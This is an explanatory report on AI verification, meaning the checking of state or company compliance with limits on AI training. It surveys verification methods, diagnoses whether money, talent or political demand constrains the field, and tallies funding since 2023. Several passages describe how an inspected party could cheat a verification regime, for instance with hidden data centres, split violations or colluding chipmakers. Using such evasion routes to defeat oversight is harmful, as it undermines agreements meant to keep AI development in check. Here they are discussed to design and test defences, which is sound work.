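# Whether AI verification is limited by research funding, specialist talent or political demand

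## What AI verification is and the steps to a working system

AI verification means checking that a state or company is following agreed rules on how it trains or runs AI models, using evidence it cannot easily fake. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both take place on specialised chips in large data centres. A rule might cap the computing power used in one training run, or require a developer to test how useful each new model would be to weapon-makers before releasing it widely.

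AI verification borrows from arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, that states hesitate to hold back a technology when they cannot see whether their rivals are holding back too. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of verifying missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union reach the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft agreement for AI, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and track AI chips to check that members respect the limit.

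The inspected party is the side being checked, and the verifying party is the side doing the checking. In a treaty between two powers, each would play both roles. The inspected party fears theft, because a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), code and training data are valuable to competitors. The verifying party fears deception by a whole state. Computer security engineers can normally trust someone involved, such as the chip's manufacturer or the cloud company. But Baker and colleagues assume that the chip designer, manufacturer, data centre operator and user may all be colluding on a government's orders, and several of the security experts they interviewed said this differs from the threats they usually plan for.

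### What has to be checked

Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. Electricity has too many other uses to serve as a marker of AI work, and data and algorithms take up so little space that anyone can hide them. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. This spares small users from intrusion but leaves a gap, since a dangerous model, once trained, may not need thousands of chips to do harm.

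Within that scope, the owners and users of large clusters of chips would declare, under strong confidentiality, what machines they have and what they ran on them. Verification then comes down to four subgoals:

- Declared training and outputs are as claimed. If a company declares that a certain model came from certain code and data, the verifying party needs evidence that this computation, and no other, produced it.
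- Declared models pass the required tests. A declaration can be honest and still describe a violation, for instance a model trained on forbidden biological data.
- Known data centres are fully accounted for. A site might run the declared work by day and something else by night.
- No hidden data centres exist, whether as separate buildings, as concealed rooms in known sites or as many small clusters working together.

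A cheat needs to defeat only one of these checks and will pick the easiest. Suppose a regime would catch 90 per cent of false declarations, failed tests and off-the-books computing, but only 30 per cent of hidden data centres. The cheat builds a hidden data centre, and the regime as a whole catches about 30 per cent of violations. A better method for a subgoal that is already strong may therefore add nothing to the whole. A patient cheat could also spread one violation over two subgoals so that each part looks small, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the overall limit.

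A live pilot has already demonstrated the testing of declared models. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises how the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused safety questions. The encrypted questions and model weights entered a sealed area of Google's own hardware after both parties had approved the code that would run there. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. Because Google was a willing partner and supplied the machines, the pilot is evidence about confidentiality between parties who broadly trust each other's hardware. It did not test what would happen if the inspected party had tampered with the chips.

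### The families of methods

Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics rather than trust in equipment. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation ran as claimed and reveals nothing else about it. However, producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the computation itself. The ratio between the two is called the proving overhead.

In recomputation, the verifying party reruns a random sample of the declared workload on machines it trusts and compares the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because AI chips can give different answers when they add the same numbers in a different order.

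On-chip mechanisms are security features inside the AI chip. One feature, secure boot, lets the chip start only with approved system software, which can then sign a certificate of what the chip has run. On-chip mechanisms can also verify a chip's location. The chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the delay shows roughly where it is.

Off-chip devices include network taps, which record a sample of the traffic between chips, and analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. If a cluster draws more power than its declared work needs, or takes unusually long to finish that work, it may also be running undeclared computations.

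Other methods rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Their strength is that it is hard to keep a large group silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. On-site inspection also relies on people, who walk through the building, count chips and fit cameras.

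Baker and colleagues arrange much of this into six layers: on-chip security features, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and intelligence work. They define a layer as a set of similar methods that could cover all four subgoals without help, so a regime with several layers can survive the failure of one. They include recomputation in the analog sensor layer because a power meter measures how much computing took place but gives little evidence of whether the declared results are real. Cryptographic proofs are not among the six. Inspections are only a supplement, because inspectors must first know which building to visit.

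*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based types. The chapters on particular methods instead follow the families above, which are closer to how engineers and funders divide the work.

### From a design to a system in use

A method becomes useful by passing through five steps. How far it has come along them is its readiness.

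| Step | What it produces | What it consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A protocol on paper and a list of ways to cheat it | Researchers' time and modest grants |
| Prototype | A small version that works | Engineers, real AI chips, and sometimes a chipmaker's cooperation |
| Adversarial testing | A record of the attacks that succeeded | Expert attackers, hardware they may break, and time for repairs and retests |
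| Manufacture and installation | Trusted equipment in working data centres | Large sums, factory capacity, years, and the consent of data centre owners |
| Agreement | Rules that a verifying party has the right to check | The consent of governments or firms, trained inspectors, and access |

Baker and colleagues recommend roughly this order for the technical steps because the later ones need scarcer people and organisations. Intelligence agencies will not lend their best hackers to test every design that exists only on paper, and factories have limited capacity. In practice the steps repeat, because a successful attack means the designers must start again.

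Most technical methods are still at the early steps near the top of the table. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, judged in August 2026 that most promising verification technologies had yet to become working prototypes. Participants at a research meeting in May were somewhat more optimistic. According to FAR.AI's summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, they saw many approaches as unready for deployment at scale, but thought recent advances were bringing them within technical reach.

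*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The post also reports that a start-up named Lucid Computing runs a testbed, a small cluster of real AI hardware on which people can build and break verification equipment. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan there and publishes the results, including the failures. This is proper adversarial testing, or red-teaming, though the account comes from the firms themselves.

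In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, Tom Milton (2026) says the testing step needs people with experience of attack and defence at the level of a nation state. Milton runs Amodo and admits to promoting his own business, but the Institute for Progress also wants American intelligence agencies to do the red-teaming. Testing would therefore need government permission well before any treaty is in place.

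Baker and colleagues think a narrow margin of error may require a sensor or tap on every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One device per server rack might be enough if the verifying party can accept a larger margin.

Time can limit progress however much money is available, because some tasks have to be done in sequence. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing and that five years of serious effort would change this. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that one device, a secure processor mounted beside existing chips, could be designed and tested in under two years. Both estimates are for a determined programme, so neither predicts when the equipment will exist.

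Some methods go through the five steps differently. A whistleblower programme requires almost no manufacturing, and Baker and colleagues call it ready to implement, though they caution that nobody knows how well it would work. An agreement could also come before the equipment is ready, in which case the Institute for Progress expects that intelligence agencies would have to do much of the work of certifying that the other side complies.

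### The question and the three usual answers

People who study AI verification tend to say that a lack of money, skilled people or political demand is keeping it from working. Political demand means the willingness of governments or firms to make a commitment that needs checking and to submit to the checks. Some people name more than one of these shortages. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya's account of a Berkeley workshop with about 40 participants, describes a tiny field short of both talent and funding.

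The case that funding is the main limit is that no company will pay for tools so far from a market, university laboratories cannot afford the hardware, and the world has spent, by Milton's estimate, less than £15 million on technical research for international verification. A single £10 million project would therefore make its sponsor one of the field's leading funders, and tools that visibly work would let governments make agreements that would otherwise be too risky.

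Specialist talent may be the limit because barely 50 people work on AI verification, even by an optimistic count, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The work needs chip engineers, cryptographers and first-rate hackers who also understand AI data centres. Extra grants cannot quickly create such people, and Cankaya thinks one person with the right skills can move the field forward alone.

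The case for political demand as the limit is that governments determined to have an agreement could start checking it now, because physical inspection can often replace immature technology, as Scher and Thiergart argue. Without that determination, no rival will allow inspectors or sensors into its data centres, and more money or engineers cannot make it consent.

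## How to tell which shortage is holding a method back

When people say that money or talent limits a verification method, they may mean that more of that input alone would help, that it is the input furthest below what the method will eventually need, or that the other inputs go unused until it arrives.

These meanings can point to different shortages in the same project. Imagine six engineers building a network tap. Four can do little until a chipmaker provides documents on how its chips communicate, and the other two are writing software to analyse the recordings. Hiring a third software writer would speed up that part, so more staff alone would help a little. The widest gap is in equipment, because a large data centre will need 1,000 taps and the team has built ten. But if a donor paid for the other 990 taps today, the team may have to change their design once it receives the documents.

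Development economists have dealt with a similar confusion over which of a poor country's many problems its government should fix first. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) recommended starting with the most binding constraint, the one whose easing would directly do the most good, even if it isn't the largest problem. For example, a country may gain almost nothing from cutting a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing if firms see little worth investing in.

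An input is a binding constraint on AI verification if more of it, with the other inputs held fixed, would bring a working method closer. Several inputs can each bind a little at once, and then the one with the largest effect matters most. Idle engineers or unspent money are good evidence of which input is binding. The size of a shortage is a poor guide, because a project may not need the missing items for years.

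Brazil and El Salvador illustrate the method. Around 2000 both had low saving, little schooling and slow growth, so listing each country's gaps would have led to the same advice for both. But Brazil was paying a real overnight interest rate of over 30 per cent in 1998, a sign that borrowers were competing for scarce savings. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much and investment barely moved. Education also raised earnings far more in Brazil than in El Salvador. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that a lack of savings was holding Brazil back, while El Salvador lacked profitable things to invest in.

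### The test and its signs

The same reasoning gives a test for a verification method:

1. Identify the method's next step towards use and list the inputs which that step needs.
2. Imagine doubling one input while the others stay fixed, and estimate how much sooner the step would finish. Repeat this for each input.
3. Look for signs that support or contradict the estimate.

The test covers only the next step because each step needs different inputs. Doubling each input separately may also show that no single input helps, for instance when a team has run out of both engineers and chips. A funder would then have to supply both at the same time.

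The list of possible shortages should include hardware access and calendar time as well as money, talent and political demand. The Institute for Progress calls access to advanced hardware a major bottleneck for prototypes. It says a single AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a rack-scale system over $3 million, and an ideal prototyping cluster perhaps tens of millions. A donor can buy this hardware or an AI company can lend it, but a donor can get a chipmaker's confidential documents only if the chipmaker is willing to share them.

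Calendar time holds a method back when tasks must be done in sequence, as attack, repair and retesting must. Funding several designs at once, as the Institute recommends, can still save some time, because the field does not lose another year if one fails.

| Input | Signs that it binds | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Funders reject good proposals, and capable teams sit idle | Funders doubt that anyone would use the result |
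| Skilled people | Grants go unspent, posts stay empty and pay rises | Employers offer too little or define the job too narrowly |
| Political demand | Finished prototypes have no user | The prototype is too intrusive or too easy to cheat |
| Hardware access | Engineers wait for chips, documents or a place to test | The team cannot afford equipment that is on sale |
| Calendar time | The schedule stays the same after staff and budget grow | The team is badly managed |

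An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Talent vs. funding constraints*, illustrates the difference between a shortage of money and a shortage of talent with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has tried to hire for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million and cannot afford the suitable people who have applied. A grant would help only the second to grow.

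Claims of a talent shortage need particular care because "shortage" has several meanings. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, distinguished five, including producing fewer scientists than the nation is thought to need and producing fewer than employers want to hire. If employers want more scientists than they can find, pay should rise, unemployment should fall, and young people will gradually enter the field in response. A national need has these effects only if someone creates jobs to meet it.

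The available data did not support the alarms at the time about a shortage of American scientists. During the 1990s, unemployment among chemists and recent doctoral graduates in mathematics and biomedicine appeared to rise or level off while national unemployment fell, though Butz and colleagues admitted that the data were sketchy. The distinction between a need for specialists and a demand from employers still matters for AI verification, because the world may need hundreds of specialists while hardly any employer has a post to offer them. Training more people would then do little good until someone paid for the posts.

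A shortage of specialists can mean that too few skilled people exist or that employers cannot reach them. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, by Santos and Hani, draws this distinction for countries. The chip industry employs many engineers who could learn to build verification equipment. If they do not know about the work or cannot get permission to do it, recruiting them or changing the rules would help sooner than a new degree course.

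In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours advises people to name the exact skill that is missing. A field may have too few experts in attacking hardware but plenty of policy researchers. 80,000 Hours adds that shortages of money and skills can both hold an organisation back, and that sometimes neither does, because its managers cannot supervise more staff or its leaders do not yet know what to do.

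A shortage of political demand is the hardest to diagnose early. Its clearest sign is a working device that nobody will install, and most methods have no finished prototype yet. Doubling political demand would not help an engineer write software this month if the budget stayed fixed, but it would immediately help a project that needed a chipmaker's documents, a government's best hackers or access to a working data centre, because somebody has to consent to each of these.

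### A worked example

Suppose a programme to build monitoring devices has a budget of $10 million for one year, and an engineer-year costs $400,000 including overheads. Suppose also that the programme can hire only 12 qualified people that year. All these figures are assumptions. The work it can buy is the smaller of what it can afford and what it can staff:

engineer-years = min(budget ÷ $400,000, qualified people) = min(25, 12) = 12

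The programme employs 12 engineers at $400,000 each, which uses $4.8 million of its $10 million budget. With another $5 million it could afford 37.5 engineers instead of 25, but it would still have 12. If six more people could learn the work in a year, the programme could pay them the full $400,000 each while they trained, using $2.4 million of the unspent money. In the second year it would have 18 engineers, at a cost of $7.2 million.

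With a budget of only $4 million, the same programme could afford ten engineers, leaving two qualified people without a job. It could hire both with an extra $800,000. The number of qualified people is the same in each case, but here money limits the programme.

The example holds pay fixed, but an employer can offer more. *Talent vs funding constraints* summarises Vipul Naik's 2014 suggestion that organisations complaining of a talent shortage may simply pay too little. If raising the cost of an engineer-year to $600,000 attracted four more people, the programme could employ 16 for $9.6 million, within its original budget. The apparent talent shortage would then have been partly a reluctance to pay more. However, if the four had left another verification team, the field would have no more engineers than before.

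Raising pay for one recruit can also mean raising it for everyone. 80,000 Hours points out that if an organisation with ten equally paid staff gives everyone a 10 per cent rise to attract an eleventh, hiring that person costs about twice the old salary.

Higher pay can hide a talent shortage. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of any increase in American government research spending went into higher wages, because most research money pays salaries and the number of researchers responds little to pay. In the example, doubling the cost of an engineer-year to $800,000 would use $9.6 million, nearly all of the grant, on the same 12 people, and no more work would get done. A funder therefore needs to look at how many people are working as well as how much money has been spent.

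### How one input turns into another

The test holds the other inputs fixed, but over time one input can be used to get more of another. Money brings in more specialists after a delay, through training, recruitment and the promise of a career. The Institute for Progress also favours prize competitions, partly because they make a problem prestigious and attract people to it. Money buys hardware sooner, provided the seller is willing.

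Research can suffer when funding grows faster than people can adjust, as it did when the American government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, its main funder of medical research. The increase began under President Clinton and ended under President Bush, after which the budget stayed almost frozen and fell in real terms. Van Reenen and Freeman (2009), in *What if Congress doubled R&D spending on the physical sciences?*, found that the rapid rise and later slowdown caused substantial problems in the research job market. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the doubling did not appear to produce a large increase in high-quality research and made some problems worse for younger researchers.

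Medical research was already a vast field, so AI verification may respond differently. A small group might absorb a few million dollars without the same trouble. But how long the money lasts matters at either scale. If a hardware engineer takes a year to become useful, a one-year grant pays only for the training.

Political demand can lead to funding, since a government that wants an agreement has a reason to pay for ways to check it. Tom Milton's case for British investment is that funding can also increase demand, because working tools make governments more willing to agree. While governments hesitate, donors can pay for designs and prototypes, but they can't consent to checks on governments' behalf.

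Easing one shortage can expose another. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002 revealed how weak its institutions were. According to 80,000 Hours, large new funders entered AI safety and related fields from 2014 and created key posts faster than suitable people appeared. Some posts that had been hard to fill later drew so many good applicants that employers struggled to choose between them. A survey of shortages may therefore be out of date after two years.

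The answer also depends on the time frame. Over three months, the number of trained engineers is almost fixed, and a late shipment of chips may hold up a prototype. Over five years, funding could greatly increase the number of engineers, so an apparent shortage of talent may turn out to be a shortage of steady funding. Someone choosing a career needs to consider the longer period, while someone deciding on this year's grants needs to consider both.

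### How the diagnosis goes wrong

The most common mistake is to trust what interested parties say they lack. In February 2011 Steve Jobs told President Obama that Apple would have put 700,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States instead of China if it had found enough American engineers. *What Shortages?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, disputes this and other claims of a US engineer shortage. Employers benefit from a larger supply of engineers even when there is no shortage, because more applicants make hiring easier and cheaper.

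People in AI verification often have an interest in which shortage gets the blame. A firm that sells verification equipment, such as Milton's, benefits if funders believe money is short, and a training programme benefits if they believe talent is short. A government that does not want inspectors can blame immature technology. Any of them may be right, but their records should count for more than their opinions. A firm short of money should be able to show good proposals that funders rejected, and an employer short of talent should be able to show how long its posts have stayed empty and what salary it offered.

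Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, recommends asking anyone who proposes a reform for evidence that a particular constraint binds, since they must believe that one does. He concedes that nobody can be certain they have found the right constraint, and that the signs depend on one's model of the economy. He defends the method as a way to set priorities that makes disagreements clear.

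The value employers place on their current staff can also be a misleading sign of a talent shortage. 80,000 Hours reported that organisations would pay a great deal to keep recent recruits, but this did not mean that hiring more people was their first priority. Hiring takes managers' time and may fail, while a good employee already knows the job.

A wrong diagnosis can do harm as well as waste money. Rodrik warns that the wrong remedy may bring little response, harmful side effects and weariness with reform. In AI verification, extra grants may mostly raise salaries if the field is short of people. Training people for jobs that don't exist may disappoint them and send them elsewhere, making the next generation harder to recruit.

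Signs are also less reliable in a field this small. With barely 50 people and few employers, one new laboratory could push up pay, and one donor's tastes could decide which proposals fail. Sudden changes may be more informative, as foreign money was in El Salvador. If a large new fund opens and receives more strong proposals than it can support, money was probably short. If the same few teams apply and ask for more than they can spend, the shortage is more likely to be of people, hardware or permission to proceed.

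## How much money has gone into AI verification since 2023

The firmest figure for AI verification funding since 2023 is $4.1 million, which three donors committed in a single round in 2024. Adding a second funder's planned awards raises the total to between $6 million and $14 million. Adding private investment, general research grants and related programmes brings it above $400 million. These totals differ almost entirely because they count different things.

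### What to count

A research funder announces roughly how much it expects to give, chooses the recipients and then pays them, and some of the money may never be paid. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds on behalf of wealthy donors, recommended $34.33 million of grants in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Of that total, it had paid $6.15 million in advance, and $9.71 million consisted of matching pledges, which it will pay only if the recipients raise money elsewhere.

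A narrow total should therefore include a sum only if it meets four conditions:

- The funder gave it specifically for AI verification, and not for AI safety or policy in general.
- The funder has named the recipients and the amounts.
- It is a grant of money. Investment in a company and free computing time go in a separate column.
- Nobody has counted it already under another funder's name.

The last condition matters because donors often pool their money. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* mentions that the Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, took part in the Fund's 2024 hardware round. The $4.1 million already includes the Institute's $1 million, so a list with a separate line for each donor could easily count it twice.

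### The 2024 hardware round

The Fund devoted the round to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A flexHEG is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could check, for example, that a training run follows an agreed rule, without revealing anything else about the run. The Fund accepted only projects that would show that flexHEGs are feasible or bring them closer to use.

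The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants:

| Recipient | Recommended grant |
|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, for a project on security layers | $778,000 |
| Earendil, for a project on standards | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
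| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three companies, Amodo, Earendil and TamperSec, received about three-quarters of the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $2.7 million, all of it to the companies. The Future of Life Institute gave $1 million, all of it to the universities and non-profits. The third donor, Blake Borgeson, spread $400,000 over all nine grants. University research on these devices therefore depended almost entirely on the Future of Life Institute.

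Even these figures are slightly uncertain. The Fund warned that some grants might fall through if donors found them too difficult to arrange. It also described every grant as general support, which recipients can normally spend as they choose. Amodo has other business, so it may have spent some of its $1.2 million on work unrelated to flexHEGs.

Four advisers to the Fund each estimated how much good every extra dollar would do for each applicant. Software then simulated how the money would flow if the donors followed different advisers, and the donors adjusted the result. In principle, a grant stops growing when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. The size of the round therefore reflects both the quality of the proposals and how much the donors were willing to spend, and an outsider cannot separate the two. The unsuccessful applications would have been better evidence of whether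 money is short, but the Fund published only the successful ones.

The Fund's forecasts are a weaker clue. It had expected to distribute between $1 million and $4 million in the hardware round, and finished less than 3 per cent above the top of that range. That could mean there were more good proposals than money, but the Fund often gives more than it forecasts. Its general round in 2024 finished 32 per cent above the top of its range, and its 2025 round 72 per cent above. Perhaps there were few strong hardware proposals, or perhaps the donors had doubts about the devices. Either way, the small overrun is not much evidence that many good projects went without money.

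The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* goes back to 2019 and lists only this one hardware round. The round made up 4 per cent of the roughly $101 million in grants that the Fund announced from 2023 to 2025. The 2025 round had separate tracks for projects on fairness and freedom but none for hardware. The new themes for 2026 are climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Fund planned to announce its main 2026 recommendations in September, and the totals here do not include them.

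Hardware companies could still apply to the general rounds, so they may have received funding even without a special round. However, one-time funding may run out before a prototype reaches adversarial testing.

### Longview's request for proposals

In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, invited applications for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms. These are changes to AI hardware or its software that make the hardware's use easier to check, and they include flexHEGs. The *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* listed expected awards of between $2 million and $10 million. It covered designs and prototypes, tamper-resistant cases, adversarial testing, workshops and a new research organisation devoted to flexHEGs.

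Longview Philanthropy was considering an initial grant of $2 million to $10 million for the new organisation, with the aim of producing working flexHEGs within two or three years. The range for the entire call was the same, so one large award could have used up most of the money.

Parts of the call had purposes other than AI verification. Longview's four priorities for designs were location verification, licences that a chip must renew to run at full speed, limits on how fast data can leave a machine, and sensors that measure a workload. The data limits mainly protect against theft of model weights. Some location and licensing work is meant to enforce American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and a government can want that enforcement without any treaty. So even a complete list of awards would need sorting before anyone could add it to a narrow total for AI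 verification.

The range of $2 million to $10 million for the hardware call was only what the funder planned to spend. Longview Philanthropy later reported that it had directed more than $50 million in 2025 across all its causes, and that its AI team had helped to start emerging fields, including hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some of that money probably went to hardware, but Longview keeps many details private. Its *Frontier AI Fund* describes a fund that supported 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025. Longview offers the report on that fund's spending to people considering donations of more than $100,000. These sources don't show whether spending on the hardware call was nearer to $2 million or $10 million.

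The call contains some evidence about what was scarce. Longview told applicants that they did not need a fully developed plan, offered to help strong candidates write one and find collaborators, and advertised for people with industry experience to found the new research organisation. A funder that already had many finished proposals would have less reason to do this. This suggests that in 2025 Longview expected to be short of teams able to use the money, at least for its most ambitious project. But it is only a hint, because some funders encourage early applications to save everyone work.

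### Governments

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP) reported that no organisation had a mandate to ensure AI verification technology would be ready if governments needed it. It also recommended that two American research funders, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation, set up verification programmes. This implies that neither had a dedicated programme at the time, though either may have funded relevant research through other programmes.

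The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's main body for testing AI models. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and another think tank, the America First Policy Institute, has suggested $50 million to $100 million. Neither figure belongs in a total of money spent on verification, because both are proposals and both are for the whole of CAISI. IFP's version would pay for 184 staff who would also evaluate models, advise other agencies and work inside AI companies.

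Britain's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Verification is a related problem, but a verifying party cannot count on the developer's help, as an alignment researcher normally can. Results in one field can help the other, for instance when an agreement requires safety tests, but most alignment research would go ahead unchanged if nobody planned a treaty.

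Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is closer to verification in its methods. It aims to give mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave, whereas a cryptographic proof used in verification does not show whether the result of a computation is safe. People who can do one kind of proof may be able to learn the other, so the programme could help to train verification specialists even though its budget is not meant for verification.

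Some public money has gone into verification. Amodo's account of the testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing describes a government-funded team of attackers. This kind of spending is hard to find because it is part of larger budgets. The totals here are minimum figures because they omit it, along with any verification grants from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Foresight Institute, which also fund science and technology.

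### Private investment and neighbouring programmes

The largest single sum raised by a company working on verification came from investors. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, a fifteen-person company founded in December 2024, completed its first large investment round, of $13 million, on 4 November 2026. That is more than three times the entire 2024 hardware round.

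Lucid's product uses hardware security features to produce evidence of where an AI model ran. Companies promise customers that their data will stay in a certain region, but a contract cannot show which chips processed it. Nexithon Technologies describes the investment as a bet that regulators will start to demand such evidence, and considers it unclear whether buyers will pay.

Lucid's $13 million weakens the argument that verification is too far from a market to attract private money. Investors will pay for the part that has likely customers, but those customers want to prove their own honesty to a regulator or a client, while an arms control inspector has to defeat a government's attempts to cheat. Lucid may spend much of the money on sales and on features that businesses want. If so, its chips and software could still be a useful starting point for a treaty, but somebody else would have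 to pay to make them secure against a state.

In October 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a much larger pledge. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that British researchers are to receive computing capacity instead of cash, worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. British cloud companies are to supply it. Some verification research could use this capacity, for example to measure how closely two runs of the same training job agree. But a cloud company is unlikely to let a researcher open a server, fit a network tap and try to break it.

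The Hewlett Foundation has announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security, with grants for universities, think tanks and other independent institutions. One of its three priorities is protecting power grids, water systems and hospitals against threats that use AI. Verification researchers might be able to apply, but the initiative is not evidence that they have received any money.

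General grants to research organisations are harder to classify. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended support for several organisations that do some work on verification along with much else. The five clearest cases are:

- $1.61 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart wrote their study of verification mechanisms
- $1.02 million for RAND's centre on technology and security policy
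- $919,000 for FAR.AI, which published the summary of the AViD workshop
- $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative
- $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers at AI companies

Together they come to $4.11 million, almost exactly the size of the 2024 hardware round. Counting all of it would double the narrow total of $4.1 million, while counting a tenth would raise that total to $4.5 million. Nobody outside these organisations knows what share should count, and more than half of the money was matching pledges that depended on other donors. The narrow total leaves all of it out, which probably understates the work on inspections, treaties and whistleblowers, because those methods need researchers more than equipment and researchers often work on several subjects under one grant.

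### The totals

The table adds one kind of money at a time. It converts pounds at an assumed rate of $1.33.

| Money included | Sum | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, hardware round (2024), recipients named | $4.1M | $4.1M |
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware call (2025), expected awards | $2M to $10M | $6M to $14M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, general support for five organisations (2025), partly conditional | $4.1M | $10M to $18M |
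| Investment in Lucid Computing (November 2026) | $13M | $23M to $31M |
| UK-led Alignment Project | about $36M | $59M to $67M |
| Nvidia's pledge of computing for British researchers (October 2026) | $250M | $309M to $317M |
| Hewlett Foundation, technology and security initiative | $100M | $409M to $417M |

The first row is the narrow total. A reasonable broad total is $59 million to $67 million, which includes the Alignment Project but excludes the last two rows. Adding Safeguarded AI would raise it further. The large sums in the last two rows could easily be cited in a debate about verification, though almost none of that money funds it.

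The first three rows are the most useful for judging whether a shortage of money is holding verification methods back, because they cover grants that could pay for research with no customer. They give a range of $4 million to $18 million, which is consistent with Tom Milton's worldwide estimate of less than £15 million, or about $20 million. Milton's firm received the largest grant in the 2024 round and would benefit from more funding, but his estimate is slightly above the range, so there is no sign that he has left out publicly known money.

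### How small the sum is

Longview Philanthropy notes that AI developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training model weights. If one developer spent only $200 million, the narrow total would be about 2 per cent of that. That total would buy only one rack-scale AI system, leaving roughly $1 million to pay the people who would work on it.

Nuclear policy is a closer comparison, because private donors there also pay for work that governments neglect. Longview Philanthropy helped to start a $10 million consortium in 2025 to revive philanthropic support for work on nuclear dangers. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, its other founders were Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens, and after a first round of grants they planned a second call for proposals in spring 2026. The consortium is more than twice the size of the narrow total for AI verification, even though the nuclear field's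 own supporters think it needs reviving. However, its grants cover many nuclear dangers besides verification, and governments pay for most nuclear verification.

At the $400,000 per engineer-year assumed in the earlier example, the narrow total of $4.1 million would pay for about ten engineer-years. That is enough for three or four engineers throughout 2024, 2025 and 2026, with nothing left for chips.

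### Spending that is out of sight

The size of the field suggests that public grant lists miss much of the funding. If 50 people work on AI verification at a cost of only $200,000 each per year, the annual bill is $10 million, and the narrow total would cover about five months of it. Most of their salaries must therefore come from other sources, such as university posts, think tanks' general funds, company budgets and grants with a wider purpose than verification. Even if the annual bill were half as large, the narrow total would leave most of the spending since 2023 unexplained.

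Companies also spend money on hardware security for their own reasons. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that protects data while the chip is processing it, and IFP sees stronger versions of it as a possible route to verification. Longview Philanthropy observed that AI companies are hiring hardware security specialists, partly to protect their models from theft. No list of verification grants includes this spending, which could easily exceed the total of the first three rows of the table. Some of the resulting technology may be useful to inspectors, but the companies decide what to build, and they have little reason to design for a case in which the chipmaker is helping a government to cheat.

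Intelligence agencies may be spending even more. IFP recommends that American agencies use satellite images, infrared sensors, informants, intercepted communications and records of chip sales to find where foreign competitors have large amounts of computing power. Any agencies already doing some of this would not publish the cost. This work mostly helps with one subgoal, finding hidden data centres, so even a large secret budget would not make up for a lack of money to build and test devices for known data centres.

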